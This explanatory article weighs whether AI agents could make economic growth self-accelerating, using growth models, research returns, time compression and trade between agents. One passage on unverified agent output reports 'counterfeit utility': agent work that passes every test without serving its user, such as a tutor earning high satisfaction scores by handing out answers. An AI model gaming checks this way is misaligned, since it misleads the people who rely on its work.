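# Could economic activity by AI agents make growth feed on itself and run away?

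## What is runaway growth, and how might AI agents cause it?

Runaway growth is an informal name for economic growth that speeds itself up. The economy's size makes it grow faster, and the faster growth makes it larger still. Some forecasters think AI agents could set it off. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, including buying, selling and research, with little human direction.

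The argument for runaway growth has three steps. First, agents do some work in far less calendar time than people need. Second, an economy that hands much of its work to agents therefore grows faster. Third, the extra output pays for more agents and for research into better ones, which do more work in even less time, so the growth rate keeps climbing without any outside push. The second step is less obvious than it looks, because a one-time increase in speed raises output without making it keep growing. A factory that doubles its speed makes twice as much this year but, without a further change, makes no more than that next year.

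The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists are less sure that it would. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may never come if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some slow input holds the process back. So whether growth runs away depends on how strong the feedback is.

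### Growth rates and doubling times

The world economy's growth rate is usually the annual percentage increase in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services produced in the world in a year. Its doubling time is about 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and a little over two and a half years at 30 percent. Over 70 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year becomes four times as large. At 30 percent it would become about 95 million times as large, which is one reason to doubt that anything could grow that fast for that long.

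Growth is linear when the same amount is added every year, so the percentage growth rate slowly falls. It is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, so the doubling time also stays the same. It is superexponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so doubling times shrink. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth in which the modeled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the table, all three paths start at 100 and initially grow by 2 percent a year. On the hyperbolic path, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice the size grows at twice the rate.

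| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Growth rate on the hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 20 | 140 | 149 | 167 | 3.3% |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 500 | 10% |
| 45 | 190 | 244 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 49 | 198 | 264 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 200 | 269 | infinite | infinite |

For the first twenty years, the exponential and hyperbolic columns are close enough that patchy statistics might not distinguish them. The hyperbolic economy takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 years the second, 6.25 years the third, and so on. These times never add up to more than 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before a fixed date.

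Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects hyperbolic growth to reach infinity. Modellers typically expect some limit to take over before the singularity, and claim only that a hyperbola fits part of the path better than equally simple curves do. Ord also shows that growth can be superexponential without any singularity. If a quantity A rises each year in proportion to A × log(A), its growth rate grows exponentially. A eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. The usual equation leaves out this milder case because it makes the rise in A proportional to A raised to some power, and any power above 1 gives a singularity.

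### A high rate and a rising rate

Explosive growth means growth in gross world product (GWP) of 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses this threshold. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter one, requiring GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 70 and it rose to 95 the next year, growth that year would be 36 percent, but GWP would still be lower than before the disaster. The 30 percent threshold is a convention and doesn't mark a change in the underlying economics.

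Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate, whether high or low, keeps rising without any further push from outside the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues test for this in AI technology by holding constant every input that comes from outside and checking whether the growth rate is higher when the level of technology is higher. Growth fizzles out if the rate falls as technology improves, is exponential if the rate stays the same, and sustains its own acceleration only if the rate rises.

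An economy can grow explosively without its growth rate rising. Suppose that machines can do all work, including building more machines, that each produces half its own cost in a year, that the owners reinvest four fifths of the output, and that nothing wears out. The stock of machines and output then both grow by a constant 40 percent a year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show more generally that an economy of self-copying machines grows exponentially if the machines' productivity is fixed, and superexponentially only if it keeps improving. As an example of superexponential growth, they describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

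Growth can also accelerate without becoming explosive. The hyperbolic economy in the table accelerates from its first day but does not reach the explosive rate of 30 percent a year until year 47. If its acceleration had stopped in year 40, it would have kept growing at 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt and consider it likely, because the strength of a feedback loop can change as the economy grows.

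### Where output comes from

Growth models combine a few inputs into output. A common form, which Erdil and Besiroglu use, is

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the level of technology, meaning how much a given set of workers and machines can produce. The exponent α measures how strongly output depends on labour. Erdil and Besiroglu set it at 0.7. With that value, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent, because the same number of workers can make only limited use of the extra machines. Doubling labour alone raises output by 62 percent. Doubling both doubles output, as building and staffing a second copy of every workplace would.

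Growth from investment alone therefore slows. A country can spend part of its output on machines every year, but each new machine adds less output than the one before unless workers or technology keep pace. Economists call an input accumulable if spending output on it increases its stock. Machines are accumulable, but human workers in a modern economy are not, although for most of history more output did lead to more people. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy.

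Technology differs from workers and machines because any number of workplaces can use the same idea at once. An economy that doubles its workers, machines and technology quadruples its output. This more-than-proportional response is called increasing returns, and it is why growth can accelerate in growth models.

### Where technology comes from

A second equation, the ideas production function, gives the rate of technical progress. The economist Charles Jones introduced the version that most of this literature uses, in 1995:

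dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the improvement in technology per unit of time. On the right, L is now research labour only, and δ is a constant that measures how productive researchers are.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of progress depends on the number of people doing research at the same time. If λ is below 1, parallel researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Ord, following common usage, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects the next discovery. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find, meaning that the same team improves technology by a smaller percentage as technology advances. This is called the fishing-out effect. A fixed team would produce exponential growth at β = 0, improving technology by the same percentage each year, and linear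 growth at β = 1, adding the same absolute amount each year.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 1.6, values picked for easy arithmetic, doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow 74 percent faster. But once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers makes it grow only a third as fast as before. To keep technology growing steadily, research labour has to grow fast enough to offset this slowdown. That means λ times the growth rate of research labour must equal β times the growth rate of technology, so research labour must grow at 4 percent a year to keep technology growing at 2 percent.

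The ratio λ/β, here 0.5, is the returns to research, r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that in a steady state r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. This means that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually improves technology by r percent. With r at 0.5, permanently doubling the number of researchers leaves technology about 41 percent above where it would otherwise have been in the long run. Economists apply the same equation to a whole country's productivity and to single technologies such as computer chips or farming, and r can differ from one to another. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, so an r of 0.5 in his paper has a different meaning.

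### The two loops

AI agents matter to both equations because they can supply labour, in production and in research. Developers build an agent by adding software to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The software lets the model use tools such as a web browser, or links several models together. Running more copies of a working agent takes more computing power and electricity, which can be bought. To the extent that agents can replace people, labour becomes an input that can be accumulated.

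In the first loop, reinvestment, output pays for more chips, agents and machines, which produce more output. This loop is weak in today's economy because there are too few workers to run extra machines. If owners can buy agents and machines together, the shortage disappears, and output can grow as fast as reinvestment expands the stock of both. That rate depends on how much people save and how much an agent costs relative to what it produces. With fixed technology, the growth rate is steady, though possibly very high. The loop can also operate inside a single company before it shows up in GWP. Cunningham and colleagues note that their output variable can stand for one AI firm's revenue, which rises as its systems improve and pays for more chips and data.

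The second is the research loop, in which better technology makes research more productive, and that research yields still better technology. The loop is tightest in AI research, where the technology being improved also does the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two channels. AI can become able to perform more of the tasks in AI research, and it can become more efficient, so that the same chips supply more research labour. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the efficiency channel with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.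 If those later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and extrapolating the trend gives infinite efficiency in month eight.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions of the example, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce in only one of them. The dividing line, for this loop running alone, is r = 1.

The loops reinforce each other because reinvestment buys the computing power that research agents run on, and research raises the output of every agent and machine already in place. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the two together and finds that income from the wider economy can help offset diminishing returns to ideas. However, faster AI research does not necessarily speed up the wider economy. In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI research accelerates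 but GWP does not, because AI gets better rapidly at the narrow skills that improve AI algorithms and much more slowly at the broad skills that other businesses pay for.

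## Does doing work faster raise the growth rate, or only the level of output?

Time compression means doing the same work, or making the same progress, in less calendar time. It can raise output once, after which output grows at the same yearly rate as before (a level effect), or it can raise the yearly growth rate (a growth effect). The two are easy to confuse because a large level effect that arrives over ten years looks like rapid growth during that time.

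### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. By a century of progress, they mean what the world would achieve in a hundred years if research effort kept growing at its recent pace of about 4 percent a year. They illustrate this speed by compressing the years since 1925 into a decade, which puts the Cuban Missile Crisis in late 1928, lasting 31 hours, and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

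Their argument is mostly about the quantity of research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimated in early 2025 that AI research labour grows about 25-fold a year, roughly 10-fold from running models more efficiently and 2.5-fold from adding chips. So once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort grows far faster than it ever has. In their conservative scenario, AI research labour grows only fivefold a year, which still makes it ten million times as large after a decade. With that growth, their ideas production function yields more than three hundred years of progress in ten years. After allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

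MacAskill and Moorhouse make this claim about technology and physical industry but not about GDP, partly because an industry that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Whether faster progress would also make the whole economy grow faster, and whether growth would then keep accelerating, depends on what exactly speeds up.

### Faster production alone

Suppose an economy is growing at 2 percent a year, and every farm, factory and office starts to work ten times faster while research continues at its old pace. Output jumps tenfold, then goes back to growing at 2 percent a year, because technology and the workforce are improving no faster than before.

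Investment makes the jump larger, because owners save part of the increased output and buy more machines with it. If the exponent on labour is 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use, output ends up about 27 times as high as it would otherwise be. But by then new machines only replace worn-out ones and keep pace with ordinary growth, so growth returns to 2 percent a year.

In practice firms would take years to adopt the faster methods. If the tenfold jump were spread over a decade, output would grow by about 28 percent a year, just short of the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would then slow to 2 percent. A few years of very fast growth therefore wouldn't show that growth had begun to feed on itself.

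Level effects still matter. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) attributes more than 80 percent of the growth in US income per person since about 1950 to changes that have only level effects in the long run, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. Americans gained slightly under a year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, which added about half a percentage point to growth each year. Educational attainment has since levelled off, and it adds to growth only while it is rising.

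### Everything faster at once

Now suppose that every process runs ten times faster, including research, investment and the growth of the workforce. Yearly output still jumps tenfold at the start, but the economy also goes through ten years' worth of change in each calendar year. Growth of 2 percent a year therefore becomes about 20 percent (22 percent with compounding), and the doubling time falls from 35 years to 3.5. Speeding everything up by a factor of k multiplies the growth rate by k, so a factor of about 13 would be enough for explosive growth.

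Doing everything faster raises the growth rate, not only the level of output, and the rate stays higher for as long as everything stays fast. But the rate rises only once, so growth doesn't keep accelerating. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every historical process had sped up equally, the same events would have happened sooner.

The growth rate rises tenfold only if every part of the process speeds up tenfold. Research labour that used to grow by 4 percent a year would have to grow by about 40 percent. The human population can't grow that fast, so AI agents would have to supply the difference. Drug trials, planning decisions and power station construction would also have to take a tenth of the time, and if some of them stay slow, the economy gains less. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human decisions to be among the slow ones. They compare the result to living through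 the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Speed that rises with output

For growth to accelerate, the speed has to increase as the economy grows. A simple way to write this is

k = k0 × Y^φ

Here k is the multiple of the normal growth rate, k0 is its value at the start, and Y is output relative to its level just after any initial jump. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly output affects speed. With φ = 0.5, an economy that has become four times as large runs twice as fast. If g is the growth rate at normal speed, output follows

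dY/dt = g × k0 × Y^(1+φ)

Whenever φ is above zero, the exponent on Y is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. The solution is

Y = (1 − φ × g × k0 × t)^(−1/φ)

This reaches infinity after 1/(φ × g × k0) years. With g = 0.02, φ = 0.5 and k0 = 1, the singularity comes after 100 years. With k0 = 10 it comes after 10 years. (The equation leaves out the further jump in output that each rise in speed would bring, which would only make things go faster.)

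In the table, output is 100 before any speed-up. Every speed-up is tenfold at the start, and the last column uses φ = 0.5. The figures leave out the extra investment that a jump in output would pay for.

| Years after the speed-up | No speed-up | Only production faster | Everything faster | Everything faster, and speed rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 106 | 1,062 | 1,822 | 2,041 |
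| 5 | 111 | 1,105 | 2,718 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 117 | 1,174 | 4,953 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 122 | 1,221 | 7,389 | infinite |

The last two columns differ by only 12 percent after three years, although one economy is growing steadily and the other is seven years from a singularity.

Whether growth accelerates depends on φ. If φ is zero, the growth rate stays constant however large k0 is, and if φ is negative, growth slows down. The initial speed, k0, only affects how soon these changes happen. With φ = 0.5 and no initial speed-up, growth takes about 93 years to reach 30 percent a year, and output by then is 225 times its starting level. With a tenfold speed-up, growth reaches that rate in a little over three years, when output is only 2.25 times its starting level. A one-off speed-up can therefore make growth accelerate much sooner if a feedback loop already exists, but it doesn't create one. A weak loop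 also takes longer. With φ = 0.1, the singularity is 500 years away at normal speed and 50 years away at ten times normal speed.

### Why a one-off research speed-up fades

A more plausible starting point than any of these is that agents make research much faster while the research workforce keeps growing at its old rate. If ideas get harder to find, the ideas production function implies that this would not raise growth permanently, even though new technology comes from research.

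For the US economy from 1930 to 2015, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate of β = 3.1, which assumes that parallel researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). When research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology then grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 percent a year. If research suddenly runs ten times faster, technology grows by 13 percent a year. But researchers then use up the easier discoveries much sooner. Each doubling of technology makes the next 1 percent improvement 8.6 times as hard (2^3.1), while research effort still grows by only 4 percent a year.

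Jones derives a formula for how long such a boost lasts. The growth rate falls halfway back to its long-run value in

(1 / (β × g*)) × ln((g0 + g*) / g0)

years, where g0 is the boosted growth rate of technology and g* the long-run one. For a tenfold speed-up this comes to about 2.4 years. Solving the ideas production function with the same numbers gives the whole path:

| Years after the speed-up | Yearly growth of technology | Technology compared with no speed-up |
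|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 1.00 times |
| 2.4 | 7.1% | 1.21 times |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.37 times |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.56 times |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.78 times |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.02 times |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.10 times |

Research is still running ten times faster in the bottom row. The speed-up permanently raises the level of technology by a factor of about 2.1 (10^(1/3.1)), equivalent to a 58-year head start at the ordinary pace. The world would get about 44 years of ordinary progress in the first decade and 20 in the second. So even a permanent tenfold speed-up of research, with nothing else added, would produce well under a century of ordinary progress in a decade.

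MacAskill and Moorhouse work out an example with slightly different parameters, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, in which technology advances ten times faster for ten years. Research effort has to jump 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent every year, ending about 620 times as high as it began. The initial jump is more than tenfold because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.75, having a hundred times as many researchers is equivalent to making each one only about thirty times faster, so speeding up researchers has an advantage over adding more of them. Without the 40 percent yearly growth, progress would slow after the initial jump.

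MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on AI research labour multiplying year after year, not just on doing the same work faster. The fivefold yearly growth in their conservative scenario is easily enough, but less so if extra researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel. They credit the economist Phil Trammell with a version of this concern in which research output rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes technology grow about 13 times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under those assumptions, especially if ideas do get harder to find.

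How quickly a boost fades depends on β, and there is good historical evidence that β is above zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so growth per unit of research effort had fallen by a factor of 41. If β were zero, that increase in effort should have made growth much faster.

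One objection is that national totals might be misleading, because researchers might spread out over more products as the economy grows, with each researcher as productive as ever at improving a given product. Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies and firms, and found the same decline in research productivity for computer chips, crops, medicine and more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample. Doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

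According to Jones, β ranges from about 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. In one of his examples, growth falls from 2 percent towards 1 percent, getting halfway in 14 years if β is 3 and in 203 years if β is 0.2. A speed-up in a field like chip design could therefore last long enough to count, for practical purposes, as a growth effect. The evidence for the economy as a whole suggests that a speed-up would fade much faster, but all of it comes from a period when people did the research.

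### Can the amount of work grow without limit?

In the self-published preprint *The Paradox of Time Compression in the Age of AI*, Long (2026) uses a different argument to reach the stronger conclusion that time compression creates more cognitive work than it saves, and that the total never settles at a steady level. His claim concerns hours of cognitive work, not GDP.

The argument has three premises. When thinking becomes cheaper, people buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. Tasks that were too expensive become worthwhile, and their number increases more than in proportion to the speed-up. And competition makes firms use the time they save to produce more, so nobody gets to take it as leisure. If each task takes 1/ρ (rho) of its former time, and the number of worthwhile tasks grows as ρ^b, total work is

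W = W0 × ρ^(b−1)

Long's main estimate of b is 1.7, which implies that running tasks 50 times faster would increase total work about fifteenfold. He adds equations in which work earns profits, firms invest the profits in AI, and better AI speeds up tasks further. He proves that this system has no steady state if AI capability keeps growing by at least a fixed amount each year, and infers that work grows without limit.

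The proviso assumes much of what needs proving. Even if we grant it, the inference fails in Long's own model, because he caps the speed-up at 500-fold. By his formula, total work then levels off at about 77 times its starting amount (500^0.7), so the speed-up raises the level of work enormously without permanently raising its growth rate. Some of his simulated results also don't fit the formula. With b = 1.1, total work can't rise above 1.9 times its starting level, yet he reports 5.6 times by 2055.

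The premises have mixed support. Long cites coal, electricity and computing as evidence that demand rises faster than price falls. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people didn't buy enough extra food to offset the productivity gains in farming, and US agriculture shrank from a huge employer in 1900 to less than 1 percent of GDP.

Long's own data give less support to the claim about new tasks. He reports that work has grown by more than the speed-up in all six fields he lists, but his figures don't show this in four of them. In software, he puts the speed-up at fivefold and the growth of work at three- to fivefold. These estimates come from counts of tasks, surveys of project throughput and measures of output, so they seem to describe tasks completed rather than hours worked. If so, total hours in software stayed the same or fell by up to 40 percent.

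The evidence for competition is better. Jiang, Park and colleagues, in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure, particularly where markets were competitive. Counts, writing for Berkeley's Haas business school, describes unfinished research by Ye and Ranganathan with a similar result. Employees with AI worked faster, took on more kinds of task and spread their work over more of the day. Both findings fit the idea that people don't take the saved time as leisure. But a day has only 24 hours, so longer working days can't sustain growth either.

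### What turns speed into a feedback loop

A feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including some at Xerox who were working on better photocopiers. This was technically a feedback loop, but it died out almost at once because a slightly better photocopier hardly speeds up the design of the next one.

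Time compression becomes part of a feedback loop only if faster work produces something that speeds up later work or adds to the labour supply, as it would in the reinvestment and research loops. The exponent φ combines the two loops into one number, which makes acceleration look easier than it is. The formula assumes that the economy would always grow by 2 percent at normal speed, which is true only if the research workforce keeps expanding.

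With a fixed number of researchers and β = 3.1, every doubling of technology would have to make research more than 8.6 times faster for the growth rate to rise. Agents that multiply as the economy grows reduce the speedup required, since each new agent adds research labour. They can also expand production. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that doubling an industrial base that makes both AI and robots would more than double output if the larger population of AIs improved efficiency at all, and that this could continue until natural resources became scarce. Their argument depends on AI and robots being able to replace almost all skilled human labour.

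## Does trade between AI agents itself add to growth?

An AI agent can ask hundreds of sellers for quotes, agree a price and pay in the time a person needs to compare two websites. An economy of agents could therefore make thousands of times as many transactions as today's. Output wouldn't grow in proportion, and might not grow at all, because GDP doesn't measure the number of transactions.

### Turnover and value added

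GDP counts only final output. For the world as a whole, that means what households and governments consume plus the lasting equipment, buildings and software that firms invest in. GDP doesn't separately count sales of things that the buying firm uses up in production, because the price of the final product already includes them. Statisticians reach the same total by adding up every firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms and uses up. Turnover, the sum of all sales, counts the same value again each time it is sold.

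Suppose a data company sells a household a weather forecasting service for $100 a year. Turnover and value added are both $100. Now suppose nine AI agents resell the service one to the next, so it is sold ten times in all, the last time to the household. The first eight agents charge what they paid. The ninth tailors the forecasts to the household's garden and charges the household $110.

| Seller | Sales | Purchases | Value added |
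|---|---|---|---|
| Data company | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| First eight agents together | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| Ninth agent | $110 | $100 | $10 |
| Total | $1,010 | $900 | $110 |

Turnover has risen tenfold, while value added has risen by 10 percent, and that 10 percent comes entirely from the tailoring. If the household had paid $110 for the original forecasts, the extra $10 would be a price increase, and inflation-adjusted output would be no higher than before. The example ignores the electricity and computing power that the trading uses. If those resources would otherwise have produced something useful, a longer chain reduces output.

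Sales of existing assets don't count toward GDP either. If agents sold the same shares to one another a million times a day, only the fees for arranging the sales would count.

Much of what agents buy will be inputs that firms use up in production, and spending on these cancels out in GDP. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) expect people to remain the end users of the internet while agents become "mid users" that do the browsing and buying. They also think some information and services may exist mainly for agents. When a firm's agents buy such services as inputs, GDP rises only if the firm's customers get more or better products.

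Even a deal with a final buyer may only transfer money from one side to the other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) distinguishes bargaining over a single resource, such as splitting a dollar, from bargaining over several, which can leave both sides better off. If a car buyer's agent talks the price down by $500, the buyer gains what the seller loses. But if the agents learn that the seller needs the money this week and the buyer has cash, a quick sale at a lower price can suit both.

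### What cheaper trade adds

The gains from trade between AI agents come from reducing the cost of using markets. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list the tasks behind this cost as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. They think agents could do all of this at very low cost. They also point out that people don't value the tasks themselves, such as compiling price lists for gas grills, so the benefit has to come from a better purchase or saved effort.

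The effort that agents save raises GDP only if people use it to produce something else. If agents replace property brokers, output grows when the former brokers find other productive work. If agents shop around so that households don't have to, GDP may not change, because it excludes unpaid work at home.

Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, expect the biggest effects from easier communication between consumers and businesses. Someone who wants a better tax preparer may stay with her current one because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. If her assistant agent could explain them to any preparer's service agent, she could switch easily, and preparers would have to compete harder for customers.

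Agents could also open markets that are too small to serve today because arranging a payment costs more than the product is worth. Rothschild and colleagues expect agents to make tiny payments practical, so a listener could pay several music services per use instead of subscribing. A newspaper's agent could sell a reader only the parts of a story that are new to her. Publishers are generally unwilling to let others reuse their content for free, but they could charge AI systems for individual pieces of it.

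Rothschild and colleagues don't estimate how much any of this would add to output, and some of the gain would be a transfer from platforms to buyers and sellers, who would keep the fees they now pay if their agents bypassed platforms such as Amazon and Expedia. The gains also depend on which agents can trade with each other. A few large firms could restrict their agents to approved partners, creating what Rothschild and colleagues call "agentic walled gardens", and keep much of the profit.

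AI agents could also match people better to jobs, homes or business partners, but Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect a smaller gain than easier search suggests. They describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited pool of partners on their behalf but represent them with small errors. In the model, when enough different traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether congestion could cancel the savings from easier search, as it might if every agent applied for every job.

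Competition may weaken too. In experiments, independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Higher prices would discourage some of the trade that agents make possible.

### Which gains can recur?

Transaction costs can't fall below zero, so cutting them can raise the level of output but can't raise its growth rate permanently. Suppose, for illustration, that searching, bargaining and contracting take up a quarter of the economy's labour and equipment, and that agents take over all of this work at no cost. Moving the freed resources into production would raise output by a third, or by about half once some of the extra income had been invested in more machines. If the initial one-third gain were spread over ten years, it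 would add nearly 3 percentage points to annual growth during that decade only.

AI agents would also add to output by making trades that cost too much to arrange today, but there are only so many of these at any given level of technology. The gains from better matching people with jobs and homes are limited too. Agents would have to keep searching because people will always need new jobs and homes, but that would only maintain the higher level of output.

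Agents can keep opening new markets if new products keep appearing. A single new market, such as one for music sold by the minute, adds to output once. To add the same percentage every year, agents would have to open more new markets each year as the economy grew. Hadfield and Koh expect the products for those markets to come from faster research and development, so the recurring gain would come from research rather than trade. Trade between agents might help research by making it easier to find laboratories or data. That would raise research productivity once, and if ideas get harder to find, it would eventually leave output higher but growing no faster than before.

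Specialisation is the strongest candidate for a recurring gain from trade itself. Rothschild and colleagues observe that technological progress makes work more specialised, which requires more coordination. Where one doctor used to look after a patient, several specialists now have to share information. If coordination costs would otherwise rise every year and slow growth, agents that keep them down would raise the growth rate for as long as specialisation continued. But the agents would only be removing an obstacle to growth, which would still depend on the technological progress that makes specialisation worthwhile.

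Hadfield and Koh also describe a feedback loop in which agents generate data as they work, developers use the data to improve the agents, and every copy benefits. This could continue for a long time in production, but in trade it reaches the same limit as before, because once an agent always finds the best available deal, improving it further can't get a better one.

### Output that nobody has checked

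Buyers can only benefit from cheap output if it does what they need. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents will soon produce far more than people can check, because computing power keeps making production cheaper while checking still takes expert time. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

c = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time before mistakes show up, and S is the expert's experience. The time t can range from milliseconds for code that doesn't compile to years for a bad investment in a start-up. Agents' work adds to output only where firms will pay this cost to check it. The rest still uses computing power and other resources, and some of it is "counterfeit utility", meaning work that passes every test without doing what its user wanted. One of the paper's examples is a tutoring system that earns high satisfaction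 scores by giving students the answers.

The amount of this waste is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is all agent labour, s is the share that people can verify, and τ (tau) measures how closely agents follow their users' intentions. With 1,000 units of agent labour, s = 0.6 and τ = 0.9, people verify 600 units and 40 are waste. If agent labour then grows tenfold while s halves, verified labour grows fivefold, to 3,000 units, but waste grows 17.5-fold, to 700.

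Catalini and colleagues expect the verifiable share to shrink. Agents take over the junior work that trains people to become experts, so fewer people learn to check the results. Firms can have AI check AI, but systems with similar designs and training may miss the same mistakes. The result could be a "Hollow Economy", with a lot of activity but little of value to people. Waste would also slow growth directly, because it uses resources that could have gone into investment.

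In the example with 1,000 units, 360 units are unverified but do what their users want, and Catalini and colleagues count these as adding nothing to output. That treatment is harsh, because people already rely on a great deal of work that they haven't checked. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that AI checkers often share the blind spots of the systems they check. If checkers with different designs caught most mistakes, the verifiable share could rise with computing power.

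They also write that measured GDP would explode as agents carried out enormous numbers of transactions. But more transactions don't necessarily raise GDP, because sales of inputs between firms cancel out. The claim also conflicts with their own equations, which leave unverified work out of output. GDP could still overstate what people gain, because it records what buyers pay, whether or not the product works. A company that pays $1 million for software with a hidden security flaw adds $1 million to measured investment. If buyers couldn't tell flawed products from sound ones, measured output could grow quickly for years before the failures appeared.

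### Who buys the output?

Most households live mainly on wages. If agents push wages down or put people out of work, it isn't obvious who will buy what the agents make.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose workers are also its customers. In a version of their illustrative example, a worker earns $100 and AI does the same job for $30. Workers who lose their jobs make up 30 percent of the lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Replacing one worker therefore saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore keeps automating past the point that is best for the firms as a group. With very many firms, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

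In the basic model, however, every firm makes the same quantity of goods whether people or AI do the work. Lower spending reduces prices and profits but not output, so the model doesn't show that automation would shrink GDP. It also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and report that firms still automate too much, but that doesn't mean total spending falls.

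*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) applies the objection to the whole economy. As wages shrink, consumer spending falls, which cuts other firms' profits and pushes them to replace more workers. The effect could be large because the well-paid office workers most exposed to AI also account for a large share of consumption.

Whatever firms earn from sales and don't pay to workers goes to suppliers, owners, lenders and governments, who can spend it, so lower wages don't make the income disappear. Suppose output is $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. Workers spend 90 percent of their income on consumption and owners 40 percent, so consumption is $70 and investment has to be $30 for everything to sell. If wages fall to $30 and owners receive $70, consumption falls to $55. Everything still sells if investment rises to $45, for example because owners spend their profits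 on more agents and the chips to run them.

Wages might not fall. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI reduces wages only if it can replace workers more easily than existing estimates suggest. If it replaces them about as easily as those estimates suggest, wages rise, but output rises faster, so workers' share of output shrinks. However, the estimates may be a poor guide to agents that can do almost any job.

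The objection holds only if wages fall a long way, owners save most of what workers lose, and neither investment nor government payments make up the difference. The reply holds only if owners can find enough profitable projects, their savings pay for new equipment instead of bidding up the price of land and shares, and investment responds quickly. Firms build factories and data centres because they expect to sell what these produce, so a sudden fall in consumption could make them cut investment just when more is needed to replace the lost spending. That could cause a deep recession and delay reinvestment, even if spending recovered later.

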